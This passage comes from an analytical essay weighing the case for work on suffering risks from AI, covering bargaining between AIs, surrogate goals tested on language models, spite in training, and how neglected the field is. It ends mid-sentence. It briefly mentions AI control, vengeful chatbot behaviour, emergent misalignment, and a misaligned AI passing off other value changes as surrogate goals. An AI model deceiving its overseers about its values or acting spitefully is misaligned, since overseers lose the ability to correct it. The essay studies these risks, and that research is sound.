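The reply still has some value despite his later argument. If the decisive event depends on how companies train AIs over the next few years, experiments can at least check whether a training method makes current models more vengeful. If such results narrowed the range in the invented example to 10–30%, the project would help at every probability in that range. But narrowing it that far would require evidence about how the whole project might backfire, and experiments on current models can supply only part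 of that evidence.

### Leaving the work to people who know more

Another reply in the guide is that we can put later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks, because they will know more about what causes them. In the invented example, suppose research will reveal whether the chance of backfiring is 10% or 50%, and our successors will go ahead only if it is 10%. The research then leads to either 70 units of prevented suffering or no change. Unless we are already certain which chance is correct, doing the research first is better than starting now or never starting.

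The result depends on the research being harmless. If publishing it gives a malevolent group ideas that add 5 units of expected suffering, the range becomes 65 units prevented to 5 units added. That range is much less alarming than the original one, but it still includes both benefit and harm, so the research again fails the rule that every probability must agree. A person who uses best guesses would probably still do the research.

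The reply also assumes that our successors will care about preventing suffering, have enough power to act, and learn what they need to know in time. If they don't care, more knowledge could make things worse. The guide acknowledges that we would still have to identify what helps future people reduce s-risks rather than increase them. It suggests norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

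This strategy is in some tension with the previous one, because an early lock-in shortens the forecast we have to make but leaves our successors less time to learn. If AI causes a lock-in within ten years, our better-informed successors will mostly be today's researchers with a few more years of experience.

DiGiovanni also notes that after years of thought, someone might find an action that is definitely better than doing nothing, but still be unable to compare it with what they would have done without the extra thought. In that case, his rule gives them no reason to have spent those years thinking.

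### Actions that help in many scenarios

We might also prefer actions that seem to help in many different futures. According to the guide, these broad efforts have the advantage of not depending on one detailed story about how an s-risk would happen, while targeted work influences fewer things and so has fewer ways to backfire. The guide leaves open which advantage is greater.

Counting scenarios can mislead us if the rare failures are large. An action that prevents one unit of suffering in each of nine scenarios and adds 20 units in a tenth adds 1.1 units on average if all ten are equally likely. And if we are looking for reasons to act, we may think of the nine first. The reply therefore depends on assuming that a failure wouldn't add much more suffering than a success would prevent, and that the scenarios we have imagined resemble the ones we haven't.

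*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) defends a related approach of giving more weight to simple and robust arguments. A long argument has more steps that could be wrong, so this is sensible when judging whether one particular effect will occur. DiGiovanni objects that the many complicated effects we leave out could together still matter a great deal. The approach also doesn't obviously favour s-risk work, because "Fewer people will die if we prevent a pandemic" is a simpler argument than most arguments about how to prevent conflict between superintelligent AIs.

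### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The simplest reply is that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can go by the effects we foresee. By Greaves's distinction, this assumption is reasonable for the chance effects of a researcher's commute, because for each way they could be good there is an equally plausible way they could be bad. It doesn't apply when our reasons for expecting good effects differ in kind from our reasons for expecting bad ones.

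DiGiovanni adds that when we notice a new way for an action to backfire, we should probably change our view of the possibilities we haven't noticed, and there is no reason for the changes to add up to exactly zero, so the possibilities would no longer balance. One commenter on his 2026 post replied that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni answered that we have evidence of biases in several directions and don't know how to combine it.

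*On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) argues that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. If this is right, assuming that unknown effects cancel out overrates almost any ambitious project. But the argument is about human action in general, so it is little help in judging how large the correction should be for a cautious research programme.

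### Does extinction work escape the objection?

Survival is much easier to define than the absence of astronomical suffering, and people will be able to see whether humanity is still here in 2100. Many possible causes of extinction also have familiar precursors, such as pandemics and wars. This helps people judge whether they are lowering the risk of extinction, but not whether survival would increase or reduce total suffering. That is disputed because survivors could spread suffering through space as well as relieve it.

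DiGiovanni's own worked example concerns AI control, which tries to stop AIs from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. In one version, the work makes it 2 percentage points less likely that a rogue AI locks in its values. Benevolent people become 1 point more likely to lock in theirs, malevolent people 0.1 points, and all other outcomes together 0.9 points. The future is worth 0.7 under the rogue AI, 2 under benevolent people, −0.2 under malevolent people, and 0 otherwise. The expected change in value is

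(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. The work breaks even when that future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI's. DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers to show how little the evidence rules out. But a value of 0.2 means the rogue AI's future is 3.5 times as good as the one benevolent people would choose. Readers who find that absurd can exclude 0.2, but they would have to exclude every value below 1.42 to be sure the work helps.

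S-risk researchers can be more confident that their goal is good than people working to prevent extinction can, since almost everyone agrees that a future full of torment is worse than the same future without it. But it is harder to tell whether a project reduces s-risks than whether it reduces the risk of extinction. If the aim is the best total outcome for all sentient beings, both kinds of work face DiGiovanni's challenge. Someone who only wants people now alive to survive avoids much of that challenge, but has given up the impartial concern for the far future on which the comparison with s-risks depends.

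If we use best guesses, extinction projects and s-risk projects differ in predictability only by degree. Suppose a researcher is 65% confident that a typical extinction project lowers the risk of extinction, and 55% confident that a typical s-risk project lowers the risk of an s-risk. By the formula above, the extinction project keeps 30% of its full effect and the s-risk project keeps 10%, which is a third as much. If she were only 51% confident in the s-risk project, it would keep a fifteenth as much as the extinction project.

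## The proposed interventions and the evidence for them

Some s-risk projects are easier to be confident about than others. Researchers can already check whether a language model gives in to a threat, but not whether a campaign for wider moral concern will help digital minds in a thousand years. The most developed proposals aim to prevent destructive conflict between AIs, and some theorems and a few experiments support them.

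### Why AIs might fail to reach a deal

Two AIs that would both lose from a war may still fight one if they make incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current research agenda on AI bargaining gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before noticing that the demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but a rival that knew of the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

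It might not help if the AIs could read each other's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency could make both cooperative and aggressive commitments more credible.

Binding agreements don't solve the problem either, because the AIs first have to agree on which deal to bind themselves to. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would prevent a crash. But if each driver already expects the other to swerve, neither will think the coin toss is an improvement.

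### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that guarantees such an improvement, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what would have happened without the change.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both raise armies. The payoffs are then as follows, with Country 1's first:

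| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could instead tell their representatives to raise no armies and to bargain as if each side would still lose 3 if their demands clashed. The representatives face the same table as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

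In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, so the demands clash in one case out of 16. At that rate, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries benefit at any clash rate above zero.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems more doubtful to me, since a representative who knows there will be no war might become bolder.

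The representatives therefore have to be designed, or paid, so that they actually care about the imaginary loss. Each country also has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that raised an army against an unarmed opponent would get 5 and leave the opponent with −5.

Two AIs could similarly agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. But if the simulation were detailed enough to contain minds that suffer, the AIs would cause the kind of harm that the agreement was meant to prevent.

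### Redirecting a threat

A surrogate goal does much the same for threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

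*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, and carrying out that threat would not harm Bob.

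The payoffs below are invented, and show changes from a situation without threats.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Bob's loss as his agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | +50 | −50 | 50 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the adverts | −100 | −200 | 200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time and otherwise refuses, thinking that Alice is bluffing. If she always carries out her threats, she can expect the same from both:

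0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = +20.

Bob's expected result is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−200) = −80 if she threatens to advertise, but only 0.8 × (−50) = −40 if she threatens to burn money. He loses the market just as often in both cases. For an s-risk, the original threat might be to torture simulated people, and the surrogate threat might be to waste the same amount of computing power.

### When the threatener does not accept the surrogate

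Alice has no reason to switch if she gets 20 either way. Bob can give her one by having his agent respond the same way when she threatens to burn only $95. Her expected gain from that threat is 21, so she should slightly prefer it.

She also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. If she thinks the agent will give in to a money-burning threat only 60% of the time, she expects to lose 10 by making one, so she will go on threatening to advertise instead. Bob is then back at −80, the same as without the surrogate goal.

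Bob could push harder by making his agent less willing to give in to the original threat. Suppose it now gives in to threats of advertising only half the time. If Alice understands this, she will threaten to burn money instead. If she doesn't notice, she will threaten to advertise as before, and Bob's expected result falls to

0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × (−200) = −125.

That is worse than having no surrogate goal at all. With torture in place of advertising, such a misunderstanding could be catastrophic.

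Alice may also know something about her costs that Bob's agent doesn't, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as an obstacle. For example, if Alice owns a newspaper and can run the adverts for $60, threatening to advertise is worth 28 to her, and the offer to let her burn $95 no longer tempts her.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and their colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. The model had to decide whether to give in.

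The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model on its own responses to ordinary threats, paired with the matching surrogate threats. The researchers also tried splitting the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
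3. In a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

The new conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its context shows that the threat is harmless. In a fourth method, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects on some tests and models. One possible side effect is that a model tries to stop people from burning money when nobody has made a threat.

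These results are encouraging about whether the target can do its part, but they don't show that a threatener would believe the target and switch to the surrogate threat. The fine-tuning experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the models could only give in or refuse. A powerful AI could also investigate the threat, make a counter-offer or retaliate, and a surrogate goal would have to leave those responses unchanged too.

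### Getting both sides to take part

An agreement that would benefit everyone can still fail if the parties insist on different versions of it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their default strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

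In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between the two people they represent. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, they could renegotiate to the third. This doesn't reward stubbornness, because each person gets 1, the same as they would have got by accepting the other's favourite slot.

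The three researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least as far as this kind of fallback. The players have to believe that nobody will punish them for this willingness, and their programs have to read each other exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

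Moral hazard is also a problem. An AI that knows a failed negotiation will be harmless may demand more, just as someone with good insurance may take more risks. Its counterpart might then refuse to take part. One solution is for each AI to make the same demands whether or not the other participates, but even this may not be enough. An AI that expects most others to participate might demand 60% from everyone, when it would have demanded only 50% from a rival it knew would refuse. Conflict with that rival would then be more likely than before.

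Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, to measure how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could pay each other than under earlier methods. But payments also gave the players more to disagree about when choosing between improvements. Random payoffs are a reasonable way to compare methods, but they provide little evidence about how often powerful AIs would be in a suitable game.

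The developers and operators of both AIs may have to cooperate for this to work, and they could rule it out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. It thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to describe other changes in its values as surrogate goals.

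The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It says models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, though this is based on its researchers' experience rather than a finished benchmark. It also warns that interventions could backfire by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped.

### Keeping spite out of AI systems

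Macé and colleagues describe how training can reward spite when developers keep whichever AI beats its rival. If developers instead kept AIs with high scores, regardless of how their rivals scored, an AI that gave up points to hurt a rival would do worse, so training would discourage spite.

Developers could also make sure that agents sometimes carry out their threats during training, so that training can penalize excessive punishments. They could remove vengeful examples from the training data, or test whether finished models will accept losses in order to hurt others. Imitation of vengeful examples is a real concern, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites Bing's chatbot as an AI that showed vengeful tendencies.

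Nadaf blocked emergent misalignment in one small model, which gives some reason to think that developers can change such traits. This result does not establish that the same method would remove a motive for revenge from a much more capable system.

Removing every tendency to retaliate could be harmful too. An AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so its owners may replace it with a more aggressive one. A better target would be an AI that retaliates only as much as needed to deter others. This target is harder to specify, and developers whose AIs benefit from a fearsome reputation may not want to adopt it.

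### Making near misses less dangerous

One way to protect against a reversed goal is to have the AI rank something harmless as the worst outcome. Suppose an AI scores a utopia at +100, an empty universe at 0, universal torture at −100, and a particular stack of boxes at −110. If an error reverses the signs, the stack of boxes becomes the best outcome, at +110, and the AI has a reason to build it instead of torturing anyone.

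This design only works if the scores aren't added together. If torture and boxes together score −210, the reversed AI will try to produce both. The designers would have to give any universe that contains the boxes a score of −110, whatever else is in it. A reversed AI might still kill everyone to protect its boxes, so the design could replace an s-risk with extinction.

An AI with the correct signs would also treat the boxes as worse than torture, so it might watch everyone on Earth to stop them from building the stack. Anyone who could credibly threaten to build it would have a lot of power over the AI. Making the boxes only slightly worse than torture would limit that power.

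How a company would apply this to a language model is unclear, since developers train these models without writing down a score for every possible universe. The design also doesn't protect against an AI that has the correct signs but a mistaken idea of happiness. For today's systems, it would be more practical to test a reward model on answers whose correct ranking is obvious before training with it, and to have someone watch the training run. Those precautions should catch crude reversals, but they can't catch a mistake about which computations suffer if the people checking share it.

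### Keeping malevolent people away from the controls

In 2020, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann drew attention to the long-term danger from malevolent people. The guide recommends that AI companies improve their security against hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances, so that one person can't take control of a powerful system. Stable democracies may also make it harder for malevolent people to gain power.

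The companies and governments that need these controls would have to adopt them, and their leaders might lose power as a result. The controls can also backfire. If a company gives only five trusted people access to its most powerful AI, the AI is harder to steal, but a malevolent person among the five has fewer colleagues who might notice misuse.

Screening people for malevolent traits could flag mostly people who don't have them. Suppose that 1% of candidates for important jobs are malevolent, and that a test identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Only about 14% of the people it flags would be malevolent. Skilled manipulators might also be especially good at passing. A positive result could justify a closer look at someone, but it would be a poor reason to exclude them. A malevolent leader could also use the test as an excuse to remove honest rivals.

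Rules that require several people to approve an important action seem more robust to me than tests of character, because they do some good even if no one identifies the malevolent person.

 They fail if the people who have to give approval are afraid of that person or share the same aims.

### Advocacy and institutions

Broader efforts try to change what people value and how they make decisions together. DiGiovanni argues in the guide that an s-risk can happen only if the most powerful agents aren't motivated enough to prevent it, so promoting concern about suffering could reduce every kind of s-risk. The "only if" is a little too strong, because powerful people could care a great deal about suffering and still cause it by running software they don't realize is conscious.

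Advocates can argue for giving more weight to suffering, for extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, or against the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering benefits no one. But wider concern might have unwelcome effects. If people came to value digital minds and so created ten times as many, the number with miserable lives would double even if their share fell from 5% to 1%. A near miss could also be worse if the AI had been trained to care about more kinds of minds.

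Advocacy can provoke opposition as well. If one group lobbies against settling space and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out, and both would have done better to agree on a safer way to settle it. DiGiovanni also worries that some people who adopt suffering-focused views will take drastic actions based on poor predictions. He therefore recommends making careful arguments that people with other values would consider fair.

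A norm against actions that risk mass suffering requires less agreement, because people can accept it without deciding how much happiness would make up for a given amount of torment. Someone would still have to judge which actions are too risky.

Reducing political polarization might help a minority who care about powerless beings win concessions and make international cooperation easier. But cooperation between governments that are indifferent to digital minds could entrench that indifference. Many people already work on polarization for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much s-risk researchers would add.

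### Is this easier than aligning AI?

DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the alignment problem. Getting the probability of misalignment close to zero may be extremely difficult, but roughly steering an AI's preferences, for example by making it less spiteful, might be enough to prevent some s-risks, even if the AI still doesn't share human values. Someone who expects alignment to fail could therefore still do useful work on s-risks.

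This comparison holds alignment work to a higher standard than s-risk work. Alignment researchers also do good if they only reduce the probability of misalignment from 20% to 19%. The comparison should be between how much a little more work would achieve on each problem, and a problem that is easier to solve completely can still be harder to make progress on at first.

Partial solutions may also require precise control over an AI's goals. A surrogate goal has to matter to the AI almost exactly as much as the goal it protects, and the AI has to keep it as it becomes more capable. Developers who can't control an AI's other goals may not be able to control this one. Avoiding spite looks more promising as a partial solution, because an AI could be made much less spiteful without developers specifying exactly what it should value.

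In the 2017 comment where he guessed the probability of s-risks, Christiano also guessed that the available direct interventions were perhaps ten times less effective than those against ordinary existential catastrophes. The best one he could think of was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion, but he thought this was much less urgent than alignment, because if alignment succeeds, people can presumably work out how to handle extortion later, with help from AI. He thought studying s-risks and looking for new interventions was much more attractive than any direct intervention then known.

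Christiano made an exception for a world in which alignment fails and civilization commits to a mistaken way of making decisions. The Center's worry about early commitments makes this exception more important, because surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. If so, waiting for better advice could be too late. Christiano also made his estimate before the theorems and experiments on safe Pareto improvements, although none of them shows that a real intervention is now as effective as alignment work.

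Developers might also solve these problems without help from people worried about s-risks. The Center expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. If they would do so in 90% of the relevant conflicts anyway, even a perfect intervention could change the outcome in only the other 10%. The Center still considers intervening worthwhile because the stakes are so high.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent reversed goals, which ruin a product, and wars that would destroy their property. They have much weaker reasons to prevent suffering in digital minds that can't complain, or to remove spite that helps an AI win negotiations. Extra work on the latter two problems is less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway.

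### How alignment work affects s-risks

An AI that shares its designers' values is less likely to run huge numbers of suffering minds as a means to an unrelated goal, and may be less willing to start a destructive conflict. Successful alignment would also give people more time to decide how to settle space. But alignment could give cruel people a reliable tool. An AI that shares common human values might also spread sentient life widely without preventing its suffering, and an AI that cares about people is a better target for threats to hurt them.

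Partial progress on alignment could be worse than failure or full success if it turns an AI that is indifferent to humans into a near miss. As an invented example, the probability of an s-risk might be 0.1% if the AI is clearly misaligned, 2% if it is a near miss and 0.2% if it is aligned.

| Effect of the alignment work | Clearly misaligned | Near miss | Aligned | Total probability of an s-risk |
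|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.32% |
| Turns some clear failures into near misses | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.51% |
| Turns some clear failures into successes | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.33% |
| Turns near misses into successes | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.14% |

Each of the three kinds of work changes the outcome in 10% of cases, but one raises the total by more than half, another lowers it by more than half, and the third hardly changes it. If the probability of an s-risk from clearly misaligned AI were higher, say 1%, turning clear failures into successes would be clearly beneficial.

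AI companies would keep trying to align their systems even if every researcher motivated by existential risk stopped, so the effect of one more researcher depends on which failures the companies would otherwise miss. Someone who wants to lower both extinction risk and s-risk has reason to look for near misses before companies deploy their systems, and to be more careful with methods that only bring a badly misaligned AI somewhat closer to human values.

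## How neglected the work is

An extra researcher usually achieves more in a small field than in a large one, because people in the large field have already taken on the most promising projects. Hardly anyone works on s-risks, so advocates argue that newcomers can do an unusual amount of good there. The size of this advantage depends on who counts as working on s-risks, and on why so few people do.

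### The headcounts

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. Its one later article on the subject, *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* (March 2024), says that very few people are thinking about them but gives no number. The counts for AI are more recent and come from *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' career guide, and from the list of problems it keeps up to date.

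| Work | People | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly on s-risks | Fewer than 50 | September 2022 |
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 | 2025 or later |
| All risks from AI | Under 10,000 | 2025 or later |
| Preventing people from using AI to concentrate power | Tens | 2025 or later |
| How to treat digital minds | A handful | 2025 or later |

Dividing 1,000 by 50 gives a ratio of 20, but the counts are from different years, so the current ratio is 20 only if the s-risk field hasn't grown since the earlier count. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on that problem. If that was the number in 2022, the ratio then was about 6. If the s-risk field had grown as fast as the AI field since then, it would now have about 167 people and the ratio would still be about 6.

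### The two main organizations

Growth to 167 people looks unlikely given the size of the two organizations that specialize in s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity in London, has nine staff, six of them researchers, according to its *Team* page. It also has four research affiliates and took eight summer fellows in 2026.

The Center has been spending more while taking in less. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, a record kept by the regulator for England and Wales, gives these figures:

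| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m |

The Center on Long-Term Risk gets its money from individual donors and from institutions including Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland, according to its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026.

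The Center lost its executive director in January 2025 and its research director that August. It says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it used the year to clarify its aims. Its experimental researchers now study how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and its conceptual researchers work on getting AIs to use safe Pareto improvements. They have started drafting policies to propose to AI companies. The Center asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget.

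The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller. Its *Team* page names seven people, at least two of whom work part-time or as consultants, and two advisers. The organization says in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* that all its money comes from individuals, and that the $200,000 it was seeking would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Its plans for 2026 included an introductory fellowship, more research on s-risks and suffering-focused ethics, and a new book by Magnus Vinding.

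Together the two organizations list 16 staff. The rest of the 50 would have to be affiliates, independent researchers and academics. The lists of advisers and trustees add fewer people than they seem to, because Brian Tomasik advises both organizations and Tobias Baumann, who works for one, is a trustee of the other.

The gap in money is wider than the gap in people. The two organizations' budgets total about $3.3 million a year, at the exchange rate in the smaller one's appeal. Spending on AI alignment and control is $1 billion, according to a chart in the 80,000 Hours guide, which is about 300 times as much. That is $1 million for each of the 1,000 people, compared with roughly $200,000 for each of the 16. High salaries and computing costs at AI companies may explain much of the difference, so the ratio of 300 probably overstates how much more alignment work is getting done.

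The large AI developers' published safety frameworks cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None seems to name suffering risks as a category, and no government body is known to have done so either. Some companies work on related problems under other names. Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages of Claude 4's model card to whether the model's welfare might matter morally, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

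### What a factor of 20 means

Suppose that each doubling of a field's workforce solves the same share, *a*, of its problem. Going from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much, as a share of the problem, as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The first doubling takes 50 newcomers and the second takes 1,000, so each newcomer to the small field achieves 20 times as much on average. For a field that already has *n* people, the next person solves about

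*a* / (0.69 × *n*)

of the problem. If a doubling solves 1%, the 51st person solves about 0.029% and the 1,001st about 0.0014%.

The advantage shrinks quickly as people move. If 5% of the alignment researchers switched to s-risks, there would be 100 people in one field and 950 in the other, and the factor would fall from 20 to 9.5. So the argument may be a good reason for a few dozen people to switch, but not for several hundred.

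It also assumes that doubling the number of people working on either problem would solve the same share of it. If a doubling solved 1% of the alignment problem but only 0.05% of the s-risk problem, the next person would solve the same share of either one, even though fewer people work on s-risks.

### When a small field can't use more people

The formula gives implausible answers for very small fields. It implies that the second person to work on a problem achieves as much as 500 people who join a field of 500. In practice, the second person may spend a year working out how to define the problem.

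Newcomers usually need supervision, and a small field has few people who can provide it. The Center on Long-Term Risk had a record number of applications for its 2025 fellowship and took four people, to keep its mentoring quality and hiring standard high. It also made community building a lower priority after several staff left. Losing a few people can slow recruitment across a field of 50, though it would hardly affect a field of 1,000.

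Newcomers also need good projects. 80,000 Hours said in 2022 that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities in s-risks than in its top problems, and in 2024 80,000 Hours warned that its most neglected problems "might be full of dead ends". Suppose that four out of five newcomers to alignment find useful work, but only one in five newcomers to s-risks does. The factor of 20 falls to

20 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 5.

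Some people would contribute more than the formula suggests, though. A senior researcher who could supervise four fellows a year would ease the shortage of supervisors that kept applicants out, while someone who needs close supervision would add to it.

Extra money may be less useful than extra people. The larger organization's income exceeded its spending by about £2.7 million over 2022 and 2023. It had planned a smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, so perhaps some of that income arrived late or came with conditions. The $400,000 it sought for 2026 is about an eighth of what it spent in 2024. Donors could probably meet that request more easily than the Center could find several good researchers, although it needs money to hire them.

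### Work that goes by other names

Many people who never mention s-risks may be reducing them. Cooperative AI researchers try to prevent conflict between AI systems, security staff make powerful models harder to steal, and others try to stop people from using AI to seize power. AI welfare research and animal advocacy could make future societies care more about suffering. 80,000 Hours cautions that only some of the work in areas like these is among the best ways to reduce s-risks.

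Several of these areas have more money than explicit s-risk work:

- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it concentrates on conflict, malevolent or fanatical people who misuse AI, and AI welfare. One of its founders, Jonas Vollmer, also co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* supports research on what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, including conflict and collusion.
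- Forethought, a research group, sought $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*.
- Philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming, by the estimate in the 80,000 Hours guide.

The next table adds some of this work to the original 50 people. The shares are invented, and the table assumes each worker costs $200,000 a year, roughly what the two s-risk organizations spend per person. It counts only half of Macroscopic's grants because some may fund projects with little bearing on s-risks, and some may go to people already among the 50.

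| What counts as s-risk work | Equivalent workers | Factor, against 1,000 in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit work only | 50 | 20 |
| Also half of Macroscopic's grants | 125 | 8 |
| Also 1% of spending against factory farming | 145 | 6.9 |
| Also 10% of alignment and control work | 245 | 4.1 |

The last row matters most when the larger field is very large. If a tenth of all AI risk work also reduces s-risks, comparing s-risks with the whole AI risk field can never give a factor above 10, however many people are in it. With 10,000 people in the field, the factor would be

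10,000 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 9.5,

compared with 200 if none of their work counted.

A tenth may be too high, since some alignment work could make s-risks worse by producing near misses. But the fields overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original emergent misalignment experiments and says OpenAI and Anthropic have followed them up. An alignment researcher at either company could have done the same experiments without having heard of s-risks.

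Adding up all the related work can also understate how neglected a particular project is. Campaigners who persuade companies to buy cage-free eggs don't use up opportunities to test surrogate goals. If only five people are working on a promising question about bargaining between AIs, a sixth may have a lot to contribute, even if hundreds of others are reducing s-risks in other ways. By contrast, someone who wants to protect AI models from theft can draw on a large, well-paid security profession, so they should expect neglect to add less to the value of their work, however many people work on s-risks overall.

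### Did others look and decide against it?

A field might be small because people looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do. If so, its small size is a reason for newcomers to be cautious.

Some evidence supports this. 80,000 Hours has known about s-risks for years and advises people who are looking for neglected problems, yet it rates s-risks below its top priorities. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) places them among "emerging priorities", which it describes as currently more speculative. Only three of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 57 summer fellows from 2020 to 2025 are now on its staff, and another two are affiliates.

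Neither fact is strong evidence. 80,000 Hours labels its s-risk profile "exploratory", so it doesn't seem to have investigated the problem thoroughly and found it hopeless. A charity with nine staff could not have hired all 57 fellows, and some who left have stayed involved. For example, Nathaniel Sauerberg, a fellow in 2022, co-wrote the 2026 paper on how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Asking those who chose different work why they did so would show much more than counting them.

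The low headcount may also have causes unrelated to how promising the work is. For example, reading about torment is unpleasant, which may put off people who would be good at the research.

The idea is also fairly new. Few people worried about AI takeover in 2015, when Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The 80,000 Hours guide uses this example to argue that odd, neglected problems can turn out to be important. But that concern later won wide support, and the guide leaves out the odd ideas that nobody took up because they were wrong. Novelty also explains the neglect less each year, since Max Daniel's talk introduced s-risks to a wider audience in 2017 and interest in AI welfare has grown noticeably since then.

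The association with suffering-focused ethics probably keeps some people away from s-risk work. The Center for Reducing Suffering promotes those views alongside its work on s-risks, and a researcher who rejects them may assume that the research has nothing to offer. Someone who values happy lives as much as preventing misery might also understand the case for s-risk work and still prefer to prevent extinction. Their absence then reflects their values and is no evidence that s-risks are hard to reduce. For a person who gives suffering extra weight, this is the most encouraging explanation for the neglect, because people with different priorities may not have taken up good projects.

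The warning is therefore fairly weak unless many people have looked closely. As an illustration, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that s-risk work is promising and that it isn't. They expect the field to be this small with 95% probability if the work is unpromising, and with 60% probability if it is promising, because of the other explanations. Seeing how small the field is should raise their probability that the work is unpromising from 50% to

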